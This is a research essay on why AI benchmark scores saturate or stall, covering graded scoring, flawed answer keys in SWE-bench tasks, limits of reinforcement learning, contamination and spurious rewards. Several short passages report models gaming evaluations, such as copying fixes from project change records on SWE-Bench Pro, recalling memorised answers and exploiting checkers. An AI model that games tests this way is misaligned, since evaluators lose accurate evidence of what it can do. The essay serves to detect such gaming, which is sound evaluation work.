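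ALE-Bench shows what happens to work above the passing standard. Dong and colleagues took runs that the contest points had already separated and marked them again as pass or fail, with the median human's result as the bar. Five models now passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten became a single tied group. Dong and colleagues then compared other ways of scoring the same runs, treating models released by the end of 2025 separately from later ones:

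| Scoring rule | Groups among the ten best later models | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail at the median human | 1 | 9% |
| Pass/fail at the contest winner | 2 | 89% |
| Partial credit, up to the median human only | 1 | 0% |
| Graded credit, continuing above the median human | 3 | 0% |

Raising the bar to the contest winner's level separates some of the newer models, but it makes nearly all the older ones look equally weak. Each bar distinguishes models only within a limited range of ability, while graded credit does so across a wider range. The later models clearly fall into at least two groups, but with only 40 contests, the third group is less certain.

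The graded score compares a result with a baseline and a reference:

score = log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline).

Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 3 count as 3. Work that fails a basic validity check also gets 0. Suppose an expert made a program twice as fast. With the original speed as the baseline, a model that matches the expert scores 1, one that makes the program four times as fast scores 2, and one that makes it eight times as fast scores 3. All three would simply pass a pass/fail test set at the expert's level. The logarithm and the limit of 3 also keep a few tasks with very large improvements from dominating the average.

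Dong and colleagues also ran four models on 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, with three runs per model on each task. They changed the tests only to print the quantity each one already measured. Three of the models tied on passes. On one task, every run by these three passed, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two made it only 1.3 times as fast. Across all 13 tasks, however, graded scores based on the printed quantities separated the models only slightly better than passes did.

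Graded credit requires a task with a natural measure of how good a result is, such as speed. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had a test that computed such a measure, and Dong and colleagues found none in a sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Graded credit also added nothing on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions where pass/fail scores still distinguished the best models.

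A graded score lets a benchmark rank strong models for longer, but it also makes the benchmark a better training environment. This is because the score provides a continuous reward, the fifth condition Wei lists for a task that AI can easily learn.

### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can keep a model that answers every question correctly from scoring 100%. If the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 items, that model will score 95%. Models that approach 95% may then seem to have stalled when they have nearly mastered the task.

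A score above the 95% ceiling is stranger, and is a reason to investigate the model before praising it. To reach 98%, a model must give the key's wrong answer on at least 30 of the 50 faulty items. If each item has four options, random guessing would match the key on only about 12. The model might share a common misconception with whoever wrote the key, or it may have memorized the key or found a way to cheat.

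The usual fault in coding benchmarks is a test that rejects correct programs, for example because it expects a function name that the task description doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 audited tasks, out of 500 in the benchmark. If no model could legitimately pass any of those roughly 82 flawed tasks, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%.

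Dong and colleagues say the tie among the ten best entries is not a ceiling effect, because the ten together solve 91% of the tasks. But to get above 84%, they must have passed about 37 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. If those passes are excluded, entries at 76% to 80% look much closer to saturation than to stagnation.

The 84% ceiling is a rough estimate. It could be too low, because a model may guess the missing function name from the project's conventions. It could also be too high, because OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and there may be more faults among the rest.

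Suspicious passes can also occur when the total score is below the ceiling. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. The overall score would not have revealed this. Evaluators can find such cases by scoring the faulty items separately, since a model that solves tasks legitimately should do badly on them.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI reports that an automated review flagged 200 of the tasks as broken, and that a separate review by software engineers flagged 249. Solving every task that wasn't flagged would give a score of 73% by the first count and 66% by the second, so the 80.3% result must include at least 56 passes on tasks flagged by the automated review,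 or 105 by the engineers' count.

Some of those passes may be legitimate, because a model can pass a vaguely described task by guessing what the task's author wanted. But according to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

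## Where reinforcement learning fails to raise a score

Premise 2 is that enough reinforcement learning will take a model's score to a benchmark's ceiling. The main difficulty is that RLVR can only reinforce correct answers that the model produces itself, so the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

### Questions that no attempt solves

How often this happens depends on the model's success rate. If the model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, the probability that a group of 16 contains a success is

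1 − 0.999^16 = 0.016, or 1.6%.

If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, the probability that a group contains a correct answer is 0.0016%, or one group in 62,500. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run contained about 333,000 groups. If every question had been that hard, about five groups would have contained a correct answer.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why the buyers of environments in Barber and Denain's interviews want tasks that the current model passes at least 2% or 3% of the time. At those rates, 28% to 39% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the questions on which a model most needs a new method give it no signal.

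A developer could simply make more attempts at each question. But a solution with probability p takes 1/p attempts to find on average, as Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, so the cost climbs steeply for rare solutions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on competition maths with groups of different sizes, and measured its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks:

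| Training | Average pass@1 | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | – |
| GRPO, 8 attempts per question | 45.4% | 10.8 |
| GRPO, 16 attempts | 47.0% | 22.0 |
| GRPO, 32 attempts | 48.7% | 44.7 |
| GRPO, 64 attempts | 45.1% | 87.6 |
| 8 attempts with hints | 48.9% | 9.0 |

Larger groups helped up to 32 attempts, but the run with 64 ended slightly below the run with 8. For the last row, a small model wrote two short hints for each problem, such as "Pythagorean theorem", without having to solve it. A hint makes some rare solutions more likely. If it raised the chance of a solution from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, for example, finding that solution would take an average of 50 attempts instead of 1,000. An extra term in the training then makes the same solutions more likely without the hint.

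Groups also provide no training signal when every attempt succeeds. If a model solves a question 99% of the time, 85% of its groups of 16 contain no failures. This hardly affects the score, because the model already gets nearly full credit for that question. When a score is high, most of the missing points are on questions that the model rarely or never solves, so a score can rise quickly and then stall.

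All these figures are based on a fixed success rate, but training on one question can make a model better at another. Researchers disagree about how much this can improve a model beyond what it could already do.

### Higher accuracy, fewer solvable questions

The best-known sceptical result comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They took base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 families and compared them with versions trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. The trained versions did better with a single attempt at each question, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the maths benchmark Minerva, the largest base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for programming and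 maths problems with pictures.

An invented benchmark of two questions shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time:

| Model | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more reliable on A but can no longer solve B. This could happen if A and most of the training questions require one method and B requires another. Training would then make the first method more probable and the second less probable.

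Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found signs of this in Qwen3-14B-Base. They collected 16 solutions to each of 240 questions before and after training on maths, and used a language model to sort the solutions by method. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but doesn't give it new ones. On AIME 2024, their base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. They also checked whether the base models had guessed the right answers. Among the GSM8K questions that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 out of 25 had at least one solution with sound working. In programming, a guess is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests.

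*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment on 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When given 64 attempts at each problem, the model solved all 29 without that training. The paper still concludes that longer training can add a modest real improvement in reasoning.

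The evidence that the trained models' solutions were already in the base models is weaker. Yue and colleagues show that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two AIME problems. Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method absent from the base model's 16 solutions to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base solutions compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, a much faster way to look things up in a sorted list. But the base model might use the missing methods if it made 1,000 attempts, so these results don't prove that the methods were new to it.

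Benchmarks usually report pass@1, which can rise while pass@256 falls. This happened in one of Yue and colleagues' runs, where pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. The fall in pass@256 matters more for further training, because a question gives no signal once the model's success rate on it has dropped to zero.

Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and each left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Even if RLVR could only make the base model's occasional successes reliable, these runs had done so for only some of them.

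*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which reinforcement learning stopped improving models that had been taught only one method of reasoning. The researchers first taught some models to reason only forwards from the given facts and others only backwards from the goal. Both reached about 80% on problems of two to five steps. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy on problems of six to nine steps, but it levelled off at about 60% for the forward models and 50% for the backward ones. A model taught both methods did better, because reinforcement learning could select the method suited to each type of problem.

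### Longer training and easier problems

Making a model's existing skills more reliable can greatly increase how often it completes long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time, even though it could already do every step some of the time before training.

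Training on the full task would provide almost no signal at first. A five-step version would provide much more, because the model would complete it about 3% of the time, so 40% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. The model could then move on to longer versions. This works only if the short tasks exercise the same skills as the long one.

The Prolonged Reinforcement Learning project (ProRL) tested whether more training would be enough. Its researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The run took 16,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI-training processor). ProRL's researchers reported solution methods beyond the base model's abilities, and the small model rivalled larger ones on some benchmarks.

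Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *RL Grokking Recipe* that the evidence for this expansion came from puzzles on which the base model had done poorly. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps the gains shrank, and performance stagnated or began to fall. BroRL, the follow-up project, used more attempts per question.

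Cai and colleagues used a curriculum, a planned progression through problems of different difficulty. They ran the model 256 times on each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed before first solving each one. In each of three rounds, they picked 10 problems that the model could barely solve and 10 that were slightly too hard for it. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these problems, and then with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

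Average pass@256 across five models and three maths benchmarks rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. This is a weak rebuttal of Yue and colleagues because the training used a teacher's solutions, and they had already found that a model could learn to solve more problems by imitating a stronger one. The result does show that a developer can raise a score by adding the missing methods by other means and using reinforcement learning to make them reliable.

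Some of the baseline scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its solutions), solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on one attempt. A much smaller distilled model solved 23.4% in Ba, Zheng and colleagues' *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026). A restrictive test set-up, such as a tight limit on answer length, may have lowered the scores of Cai and colleagues' models. If so, part of the gain could come from learning to work within that set-up.

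### Partial credit when the model always fails

Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than improve on existing successes. They adapted the puzzle game Manufactoria, in which a player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The model had to write the factory as a program in a language invented for the experiment, which it could not have learned from the internet. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept any tape that contained a particular sequence of colours.

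Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO with pass/fail rewards made no progress. The team then rewarded each program for the fraction of tests it passed, so that the model could learn even when no program was fully correct. Training still stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions.

But training with partial credit had improved the model enough that it occasionally solved a puzzle completely. When the team switched back to pass/fail marks, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly. The final model solved essentially all the test puzzles. None of these were among the 742 used for training, so the model had learned a method that worked across the puzzle family.

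Even with zero successes in 12,800 attempts, the base model's true success rate could have been as high as about 1 in 4,000 by the usual 95% standard. This hardly matters for premise 2, because the score rose from 0% to nearly 100% on a test that the base model could not pass in any practical number of tries.

Training on easier puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only some kinds of puzzle worked. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and then on the target puzzles again. The model nearly mastered the target puzzles after practice at recognizing patterns in the tape, but practice at treating the colours as digits of a number did not help much.

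The method also failed on a harder family of Manufactoria problems. Partial credit rose a little and levelled off, while the rate of complete solutions stayed at zero. When the same team trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, it scored 70% to 85% on new problems as hard as the training ones. It scored below 10% on the hard versions and near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution. A developer who trains on problems resembling a benchmark therefore needs some that are close to the benchmark's hardest items.

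### A limit of reinforcement learning or of one recipe?

Ba and colleagues tested a different training algorithm, an evolution strategy, on the same kind of reward. It makes many copies of a model with small random changes to its parameters, scores each copy and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. GRPO instead adjusts the probability of each token. The researchers gave both methods about the same amount of computation. The first three models in the table were trained on GSM8K, and their scores are averages over six benchmarks. The last was trained on harder maths, and its scores are averages over four maths benchmarks.

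| Model | pass@1: base / GRPO / evolution | pass@32: base / GRPO / evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0 / 42.9 / 41.5 | 80.2 / 79.9 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1 / 47.1 / 45.9 | 78.6 / 77.0 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1 / 61.0 / 59.6 | 83.0 / 81.5 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 52.9 / 49.9 | 77.4 / 78.0 / 78.9 |

The evolution strategy had the highest pass@32 in every row, so a model can learn from a checker without losing coverage. But the strategy beat the base model by only 0.1 to 1.8 points. GRPO had the highest pass@1 every time, so a developer who wanted a better benchmark score would still choose GRPO.

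Even GRPO does not always reduce the range of questions a model can solve. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR raised average pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for a Llama model of the same size. The average change of −0.5 points does not show how much the effect varied between models.

Cheng and colleagues found similar variation with up to 1,024 attempts per question. After 200 steps of GRPO on maths problems, Qwen3-14B-Base usually had a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024 on maths benchmarks, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On BoxNet, a puzzle task the base model rarely solved, both measures rose: pass@1 went up by about six points, to 9.9%, and pass@1024 by 17 points, to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

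Cheng and colleagues explain these differences with a mathematical model in which the solver first picks a method and then carries it out. Training changes how often it picks each method. Coverage at N attempts depends mainly on questions with a success rate of around 1/N, so it grows when training makes the methods for those questions more common and shrinks when training makes them rarer, even if no new method appears.

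The dispute is therefore mostly about fairly short training runs with pass/fail rewards, on problems that the base model can already solve given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues' result is sound for such runs, but it is not a general limit on reinforcement learning. Changing how the model gets its first successes, for example through partial credit, hints or related tasks, seems to matter more than changing the algorithm.

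Most of this evidence comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The leading developers train larger models for longer, and Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its computing power for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between o1 and o3. The smaller experiments show what can go wrong, but not how often it does at the leading developers' scale.

### What each success costs

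A method that eventually works may still need too much compute to be practical. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model can gain from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model predicts each token and then learns what the token was. Ord estimates that this supplies at most 16 bits per token at the beginning and about 3 bits by the end. In reinforcement learning, a pass/fail mark supplies at most 1 bit for a whole attempt.

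A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt, or 0.0001 bits per token if the attempt is 10,000 tokens long. Ord suggests that an attempt at a software task near the limit of what OpenAI's o3 can do might take a million tokens, which would lower the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token.

The maximum of 1 bit applies only when the model succeeds half the time, since the result is then hardest to predict. For a success rate p, the average information in a mark is

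−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, this is only 0.011 bits. A success would be very informative, but nearly every attempt ends in the failure that anyone would have expected. The cost of finding one success rises with both the difficulty of the task and its length:

| Success rate per attempt | Tokens per success, 10,000-token attempts | Tokens per success, million-token attempts |
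|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20,000 | 2 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 billion | 1 trillion |

The last figure is about a tenth of Ord's estimate of the number of tokens in GPT-4's training data, and that many tokens would yield one correct answer to one question.

Ord's figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. One bit about whether a solution worked may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a hasty internet comment, and partial credit can provide more than one bit per attempt. Ord thinks reinforcement learning can take a model very far in a narrow area, and he does not conclude that it will stall on the tasks developers choose. He expects the inefficiency to weaken progress in other areas.

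His argument is therefore a poor objection to premise 2 for benchmarks with short answers, where each attempt takes little compute. It is a stronger objection for tests that take an agent hours or days, especially if the checker gives a single mark at the end.

### Curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues tried to predict how far a run would go before paying for all of it. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models on maths problems and tested them on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. In the terms of the argument, this is training on lookalikes. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the computing power:

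R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R is the success rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the upper limit the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Their best recipe for a model with 8 billion parameters had a fitted ceiling of A = 61%. If a model started at 30%, with C_mid at 2,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1, the curve would put it at 45.5% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 54.8% after 8,000 and 59.2% after 32,000. The last fourfold increase in compute would add 4.4 points, and further training would never take the model past 61%.

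A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the results up to 100,000. This is direct evidence against the simplest version of premise 2, in which a developer takes any model and adds computing power until it gets everything right.

But the ceiling depends on both the model and the training recipe. With an earlier recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers also raised the ceiling. A much larger model had a far higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much computing power for reinforcement learning. Recipes that looked better in short runs sometimes had lower ceilings, so a stalled run may reflect the recipe more than the benchmark.

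Results from 2026 make the fitted ceilings look less certain. Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with a log-linear one, in which each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps of their runs almost perfectly. When the researchers extended the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computing power, the run on maths alone stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the run on maths and programming followed the S-shaped curve and levelled off.

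A log-linear curve must eventually fail for any score capped at 100%, but it could fit most of the range below that. You can't reliably tell from a short run which curve applies. Predictions were also less reliable for programming and planning benchmarks than for maths, the main subject of the training. Khatri and colleagues had tested mainly on problems from the same collection as the training set, where scores are easier to predict.

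### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems seem to be the hardest test of premise 2, because no one has shown that a solution is within reach. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each.

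The model made progress on about 9% of the 4,000 problems and solved a smaller share outright, so a benchmark made of these problems would be far from saturated. The 9% is still remarkable because the model could not have memorized solutions that nobody had found. This counts against reading Yue and colleagues as saying that a trained model can only repeat solutions from its training text. It does not show that reinforcement learning went beyond the base model, because that would require giving the base model many attempts at the same problems.

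The other 91% also does not show that reinforcement learning had reached its limit. OpenAI did not train the model on these problems, so the effect of such training is unknown. The model also got only one prompt for most problems, which is too few to distinguish a problem it would solve once in 50 tries on average from one it would never solve. In 50 tries, it would have about a 64% chance of solving the first kind at least once. Some of the problems may have no solution as mathematicians posed them.

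Training directly on open problems would need a checker that works without an answer key. A proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language, can do this. But the model would still have to find a first correct proof, and a pass/fail verdict on a complete proof doesn't show which failed attempt came closest. A developer would probably have to start with solved problems, or divide an open problem into smaller results that the proof assistant could check separately.

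### When training can reach the ceiling

Reinforcement learning is most likely to saturate a benchmark when the model can already solve nearly every item occasionally. A developer can check this before training by having the model attempt each item a few hundred times, or similar items if the benchmark is private. If the model solves 90% of the items at least once, training can reinforce those successful attempts. The remaining 10% will limit the score unless training on other questions helps the model solve them.

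If the model never succeeds at a task, the developer needs a way to build up to it. Sun and colleagues' puzzles show that partial credit or well-chosen easier tasks can help, but neither is guaranteed to work. The benchmark of 128-bit keys has no easier tasks that would help.

Attempts must also be quick enough to repeat many times. A success rate of 1 in 1,000 is manageable when an attempt takes seconds, but a serious problem when it takes days. Even when successes are plentiful, training makes them reliable only if the model and recipe are good enough, and it did not do so in the runs that levelled off at 50% or 60%. Reinforcement learning on a benchmark's own items has also stopped well short of 100%, as "Recalled answers, familiarity with the task, and skill" describes.

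Premise 2 is therefore false if it covers a fixed model and every checkable benchmark. It is much more plausible if the developer can change the model, buy better training tasks and try again for several years. Wei's forecast allows for all of these, so a stalled experiment on a small model is only weak evidence against it. But if a developer saturated a benchmark this way, some of the improvement would come from the larger model or the teacher's solutions.

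The checker also has to be accurate, because marking errors can keep a score below 100% or let a model reach 100% by exploiting the checker.

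## Recalled answers, familiarity with the task, and skill

According to premise 4, a gain from targeted training is weaker evidence of a model's ability than the same gain without such training. How much weaker depends on what the training changed. A score can rise because the model recalls the test items, has become familiar with that kind of test, or has gained a skill.

A model recalls an answer when it has seen the question or its solution before and reproduces what it retained. Familiarity means knowing the format and habits that suit a test, such as writing the answer where the grading program reads it, keeping within the length limit, or guessing when unsure. Skill is the ability to solve the problems themselves, and it carries over to tasks that look different. A habit like checking one's work could count as either, so here it counts as familiarity if it helps only on tests of one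 form and as skill if it helps more widely.

Suppose a model's score on a maths benchmark rises from 60% to 80%. If the whole gain had one source, further tests should give these results:

| Source of the gain | New items, same format | New items, unfamiliar format | Lead over the old model on new items once both have practised the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 60% | none |
| Familiarity | 80% | 60% | none |
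| Skill | 80% | 80% | 20 points |

Gains in benchmark scores usually come from a mixture of recalled answers, familiarity with the task, and skill. New questions in the same format, such as the private questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*, reveal recalled answers but cannot separate familiarity from skill.

### Fixes that models had already seen

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified and their reference solutions come from public GitHub projects, which many developers use to train their models. OpenAI therefore checked for recalled answers in its February 2026 audit, which also found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks.

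At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three. A further 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

Passing one of these flawed tasks can be a sign of recall. The tests for one task from Django, a framework for building websites, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". That information comes from release notes written after the repair, so a programmer facing the original fault could not have read it. On a new project, the model would have nothing similar to recall.

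To find out how extensive the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 received the task's identification number, its description, the reference fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to elicit information about the task from the other model, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model graded how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. Because GPT-5 had the solution and might have given it away, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. Staff then manually reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

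All three models reproduced material from at least some tasks. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 named the right file and method and wrote out the exact condition the fix had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the changed code. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix from only the task's ID.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen these tasks in training, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI published examples without saying what share of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce. A model that reproduces a fix over 15 turns of questioning also might not use it unprompted during a test. The `edit_only` case is better evidence of unprompted use, since it happened in an ordinary attempt. The same probing found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete fix word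 for word.

The models probably learned these solutions from public code during pretraining, so the recall need not have come from reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, including recall. In one set of experiments, reinforcement learning raised a maths score by more than 20 points even when the rewards were unrelated to the answers.

### Gains from random rewards

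Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual checker with several worse ones. They measured the gain in accuracy on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
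| Chance | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Training with correct marks raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than training with random marks. Anyone who had seen only the 29.1-point gain would have concluded that the model had learned a great deal of mathematics from the checker's marks.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. Random rewards favour right and wrong attempts equally, so their effects should otherwise cancel out. If the rule limits an increase to 20% per update, a token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96%, while one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Because likely tokens can gain more, training can push a model towards what it already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to reason by writing code that they never run, and the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to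 over 90% under spurious rewards. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which tended to reason differently.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose a simpler explanation, that Qwen had memorized the test. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the model, it could not complete any of the problems from their first 60%.

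A related model, Qwen2.5-7B, received only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the original question, which was about whether 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Mathematical skill would not enable a model to predict the rest of the question.

Wu and colleagues also traced some of the gain to the prompt format rather than to remembered problems. The untrained Qwen model scored much lower when the prompt used the official chat template, a fixed layout for conversations that it had not learned to use. Much of the apparent improvement from training only returned the model to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, compared the starting scores in seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores.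 They similarly argued that some of the gains came from measuring the untrained models badly.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions, so that it could not recall the answers. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it. They conclude that contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, is the main reason random rewards had worked.

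The memorization is beyond serious doubt, but the conclusion about its effect is less certain. Evaluating a long arithmetic expression is very different from solving a competition problem, so random rewards may have failed on arithmetic because the model had no useful tendency there for them to strengthen.

Later experiments give some support to this objection. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that the clipping effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen-Math cannot explain. They argue that random rewards seldom reinforce a strong model's mistakes because it makes few of them. But they tested mainly on MATH-500, and they cite a study in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

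In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested on synthetic arithmetic problems to avoid old benchmarks. They compared versions of the open model OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training. Random rewards had little effect on versions saved before mid-training, a stage in which the model's developers switched from general web text to a selected mixture with more task-focused material. With later versions, some runs improved dramatically.

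In their most careful comparison, a version from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training learned from identical attempts with identical random marks. There were 16 runs for each combination:

| Version that wrote the attempts | Version that learned from them | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
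| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

Since the attempts and marks were the same, the number of accidentally rewarded mistakes cannot explain why the later version gained more. Mao and colleagues suggest that this version already had abilities it was not fully using. In another experiment that fits this idea, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem step by step and give the answer in a set form. The best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%.

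The best runs make the effect look larger than it is. One run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain in its group was 4.5 points. Picking the best run requires marking the results against correct answers, which is the information that random rewards were supposed to withhold. A developer who started one run with random rewards should expect a gain close to the average.

*Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of research on unreliable verifiers, treats the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. It also reports that the original gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the Qwen model's release. Whatever the cause, a large gain on an old benchmark does not show that a model learned anything from the checker's verdicts. A run with random rewards is therefore a useful control.

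### Answers in a box

In *Spurious Rewards*, rewarding the format alone produced nearly half the gain that rewarding correct answers did. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) shows how this can happen on tests outside mathematics. When asked for Anna's average speed over 100 metres, Qwen2.5-7B ends its response by giving the answer as B, 5 m/s. A version trained by reinforcement learning on maths also chooses B, but puts the letter in the box that maths checkers look for. A program that reads only boxes marks the original model wrong and the trained one right.

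On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school-level multiple-choice questions, the measured gain from training was 30.6 points when the marking program read only boxed answers. It fell to 9.8 points when Lyu marked the same responses with a program that accepted a clearly stated answer anywhere in the text.

Lyu repeated this for four pairs of models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The marking programs came from public code. They reported an average gain of 22.5 points, and the more tolerant program found 4.0. The share of the gain that was due to format is therefore

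(22.5 − 4.0) / 22.5 = 82%.

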